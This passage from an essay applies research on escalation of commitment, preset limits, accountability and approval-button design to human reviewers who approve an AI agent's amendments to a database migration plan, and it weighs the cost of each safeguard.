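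The options were also worded differently depending on the feedback. Employees who read praise could "save" $40,000 or try to earn the money back, while those who read blame could accept a loss or risk a bigger one. So we can't tell how much of the difference came from the praise itself. The employees also only imagined having authorised the money, which probably commits people less than actually authorising it.

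Dunegan and colleagues concluded that replacing managers is disruptive and may not be justified. They suggested keeping the original managers and presenting disappointing results negatively. But in a real company, a reviewer who expects blame for a bad estimate has a reason not to mention it. Their experiment couldn't reveal this risk because the employees received the bad news automatically.

Some evidence also comes from real decisions. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) concluded from data on banks that turnover among top managers led banks to pull back from losing commitments. A new manager may judge a losing commitment more objectively, but she can also blame the losses on her predecessor, which gives her a reason to admit them early.

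### What a successor inherits

A new reviewer has no mistake of her own to defend, but she may like the plan as much as the person who approved it. In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (*Preference-based escalation*, 2009) found that preference explained the whole difference in reinvestment between people who had chosen a course of action and people who hadn't. Those who hadn't chosen it but preferred it reinvested about as much as those who had. If this is right, handing over the migration file helps only when the new reviewer has doubts about the plan. The company could pick a sceptic, but she would probably refuse more of the good amendments too.

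A successor can also come to identify with the first decision maker. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, ran three experiments in which every participant took over from someone else:

- 55 students divided $10 million between two divisions after a predecessor's choice had done badly. Those who had imagined his thoughts and feelings gave more to his division than those who had tried to be objective (*d* = 0.58).
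- 54 students decided on a pay rise and extra holiday for a poorly performing employee. Those who had first imagined a day from the point of view of the manager who hired him were more generous (*d* = 0.59).
- 33 economics students divided money between the two divisions. Those who had just written about working with other people gave more to the predecessor's choice than those who had written about working alone (*d* = 0.96).

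These estimates are probably too high. With about 27 people per group, an effect in the first two experiments had to reach a *d* of roughly 0.54 to be significant, so a significant effect could hardly have been much smaller than the one reported. None of the participants had made the original decision, so the experiments also don't show that a sympathetic successor escalates as much as the person she replaced.

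Still, they point to a difficulty with handovers. The colleague needs to know why the reviewer accepted write access, but if she learns this by following the reviewer's reasoning, she may adopt it. A note listing the facts and the conditions of each approval might make this less likely than a conversation in which the reviewer defends the plan, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

Past spending can influence a successor even if she feels no connection with the spender. *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (Olivola, 2018) found this in eight experiments with 6,076 people. *How Other People's Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one scenario, in which people imagined being full after a few bites of a rich cake. They were more likely to finish it if a friend had paid $60 for it at a bakery 45 minutes away than if the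 friend had bought it on sale locally for $15. In another version, the buyer's being a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger made no obvious difference.

Olivola found that the interpersonal sunk cost effect did not depend on whether the other person could see the choice, so politeness doesn't seem to fully explain why someone would finish a friend's cake. Dislike of waste doesn't seem to fully explain the effect either. *Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste* reports four preregistered experiments with 1,481 people, some using scenarios where the investment could still serve another purpose. Imagined choices are limited evidence about real ones, but *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports that people also persisted longer in an actual task after a partner had put effort into it.

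So the colleague may be reluctant to waste the $400,000 the company has spent on the migration, even though she spent none of it. One remedy would be to give her a file that states the remaining costs but not the past ones. This would hide some useful information, since a project that has gone far over budget is likely to do so again. A compromise would be to give her the overrun as a percentage.

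### Setting limits before approval

A company can also set minimum targets for a project before anyone has a plan to defend, and change course if the project misses them. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people more responsive to evidence that a project was failing, and this was one of the most effective.

In the migration, the reviewer could write down three limits before she approves the plan. The plan must come back for a full review if the outage exceeds four hours, if the agent doesn't compare every record, or if the company would keep the old database for less than thirty days. Three of the five amendments would break these limits. The other two, write access and the contractor's tool, would not, because she didn't think to set limits on them.

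In research on managers deciding about a new product, stopping rules that the managers set for themselves did little to reduce escalation, perhaps because it is hard to define an accurate rule in a complex situation. The managers also distorted the information they received, so that the product looked more successful than it was. Committing in advance to an informed rule from an outside source reduced escalation more, and also reduced the distortion.

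That is an argument for company-wide limits, such as a ban on deleting any backup within thirty days. People who have seen earlier migrations go wrong can write these limits, so the limits don't depend on what one reviewer foresees. A personal limit still has one advantage, because it gives the reviewer an earlier decision that favours refusal. If she wants to be consistent, she has a reason to reject the 1% sample.

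A limit is useful only if it is hard to change. If the agent can request a five-hour outage and ask to raise the limit to five hours in the same message, the reviewer is again judging an amendment to something she approved. The company could require a different person to approve any change to the limits, which would take much less time than having that person review every amendment.

### Answering for how the decision was made

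Simonson and Staw also reported that people escalated less when they expected others to evaluate how they had decided, which researchers call process accountability. Accountability for the outcome tended to increase escalation. This seems reasonable, since people whose reputations depend on the result have a reason to keep trying for a good one, and having to explain their reasoning gives people a reason to look at the evidence carefully.

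The result did not replicate. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect. They also found none in a second experiment, which is especially informative because its larger sample and stronger form of accountability should have made an effect easier to detect. A replication atlas's entry for *Deescalation strategies* lists no other attempts, so it includes no direct replication of Simonson and Staw's finding about preset targets.

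Process accountability might need more time than these experiments allowed. *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* argues that it makes people search for information in a less biased way, so it should have more effect later in a failing project. It could therefore be useful over five amendments even if it has no effect on a single decision. But several experiments have found that people responsible for a failure don't search more one-sidedly than others, so there may be little bias to correct.

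Process accountability may also suit some judgments better than others. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that it improved judgment more than outcome accountability did in simple tasks, where each fact counts separately. The advantage did not extend to complex tasks, where the meaning of one fact depends on another. The migration is complex in this sense, so a reviewer could explain each of her five approvals well and still miss their combined effect.

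The people who evaluate the reviewer also matter. In research by Umphres (2020) with 2,754 American adults, observers rated decision makers as more competent, warm and confident if they escalated after an earlier investment. Without an earlier investment, the pattern reversed. If a manager has the same preference, asking the reviewer to account for her decisions could make her more committed to the plan. Choosing evaluators with no stake in the migration wouldn't necessarily help, since the observers in these experiments had no stake in the projects either.

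Simonson and Staw found that making failure less threatening also worked. This seems to conflict with the results from the engineering firm, where employees praised for their original decision were the most likely to continue. The reason may be that "You showed good judgment" also implies that the project was a good idea, while "this won't affect your career" doesn't. A manager could tell the reviewer that she was right to trust the two-hour estimate at the time and that the estimate was wrong, but it is unclear whether this would make her more willing to stop.

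### When approving is the only action available

Security advice for AI agents often requires a reviewer to click to approve anything risky. This prevents an amendment from going through while the reviewer is away, but it also makes approval an action and refusal a failure to act. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, found that this difference can affect escalation of commitment after bad news.

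The study used an adapted version of the scenario about the plane that radar couldn't detect. Participants imagined that they had started a $10 million project and spent half the money when a competitor launched a better product. For some, the project would end unless they chose to "take action" and authorise the next budget. For others, the money was already allocated, so the project would continue unless they took action to stop it. Everyone rated their willingness to continue from 0 to 100.

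In the first experiment, with 82 students, the average rating was 57 when continuing required action and 40 when stopping required action. The gap was between 8 and 11 points in the other three experiments, and the pooled effect was *d* = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53). For the fourth experiment, the pooled effect uses the ratings people gave after thinking about how they would feel if the project succeeded or failed. Using the ratings they gave beforehand would lower it to about 0.33.

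Feldman and Wong attribute this to the urge to act, which was much stronger after bad news than after good news in a preregistered pretest. So a required click could make the reviewer more cautious while the migration is going well and less cautious once it is in trouble. If the migration is failing and the only button is labeled "approve extension", pressing it may feel like the responsible choice.

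There are several reasons to keep the click. All four experiments used the same imaginary project, and the two versions differed in how the company had set aside the money as well as in the wording. Every participant had started the project, so we don't know whether a colleague who inherited it would react differently. Most importantly, if amendments took effect unless someone objected, an inattentive reviewer would approve everything. That would be a much bigger problem than a shift of about ten points on a scale of willingness.

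A better solution might be to make refusal an action too. The prompt could show two buttons of equal size, "extend to nine hours" and "restore the old database now", each with a description of what happens next, and nothing would change until the reviewer pressed one. Feldman and Wong did not test a choice between two actions, but that condition would be easy to add to their experiment.

### Rotation, audits and dashboards

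For teams that review AI-written code, Yu and colleagues propose three safeguards:

- rotating reviewers, so that nobody handles too large a share of an agent's submissions
- having a second person check long runs of approvals by one reviewer
- showing reviewers how their own approval rate has changed, next to data on later defects

They offered these as implications of the rising approval rates on GitHub and did not test them. Their main concern was habituation, and a remedy for that may not reduce commitment. Under a rotation policy, the database reviewer might handle fewer plans but still decide on every amendment to the ones she approved. To address commitment, the company would have to change the reviewer between the plan and its amendments, and the evidence for doing that is mixed.

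Long runs of approvals are hard to interpret. If 97% of an agent's requests are sound, a reviewer who never makes a mistake will approve the next 50 in a row about 22% of the time:

$$0.97^{50} \approx 0.22$$

A reviewer who approves everything will always produce a run of 50 approvals, so such a run is less than five times as likely from a careless reviewer as from a perfect one. If most reviewers are careful, most of the runs that the company checks will come from careful reviewers. People who know that the company checks these runs can also avoid a check by refusing something harmless every so often. Checking a random sample of approvals would be harder to evade, particularly if the second reviewer didn't know what the first had decided.

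Monitoring in general has slightly more support. In an experiment by Kirby and Davis (1998), closer monitoring reduced escalation. But that doesn't show that a chart of one's own approvals would have the same effect. Without the data on defects, the chart could lead reviewers to refuse more amendments whether or not the amendments were getting worse.

### What the safeguards cost

Any of these measures could make a reviewer stricter about everything. Suppose an agent sends 100 amendments, of which 10 are unsound. Without a safeguard, she approves 47% of the unsound ones and 95% of the sound ones. With it, she approves 40% and 90%. The safeguard then prevents 0.7 bad approvals on average and causes 4.5 more refusals of good amendments. Ignoring the extra work, it is worth having only if

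$$\frac{\text{harm from a bad approval}}{\text{harm from refusing a good amendment}} > \frac{90 \times 0.05}{10 \times 0.07} \approx 6.4$$

Deleting the only backup of the customer records easily passes this test, but a harmless change to the schedule probably doesn't. Wrongly approving the deletion could be a disaster, and wrongly refusing it means paying for storage a little longer.

The extra work can take more time than the refusals are worth. With the earlier figures of five hours for a full review and one for an amendment alone, bringing in a new colleague each time adds 400 hours over 100 amendments, or about 570 hours for each bad approval prevented. Bringing in a new person only for amendments that can't be undone or that break a preset limit would take less time.

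Studies of ways to reduce escalation can't supply real numbers for this calculation, because they have mostly used cases in which nobody could stop too early. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that persisting with a failing project had a different effect on later escalation than abandoning a promising one. Companies usually hear about the bad amendments they approved but seldom find out which refused amendments were good. Reviewers who learn only from that record may become too strict, so a trial of any safeguard should also send some refused amendments to an independent expert.
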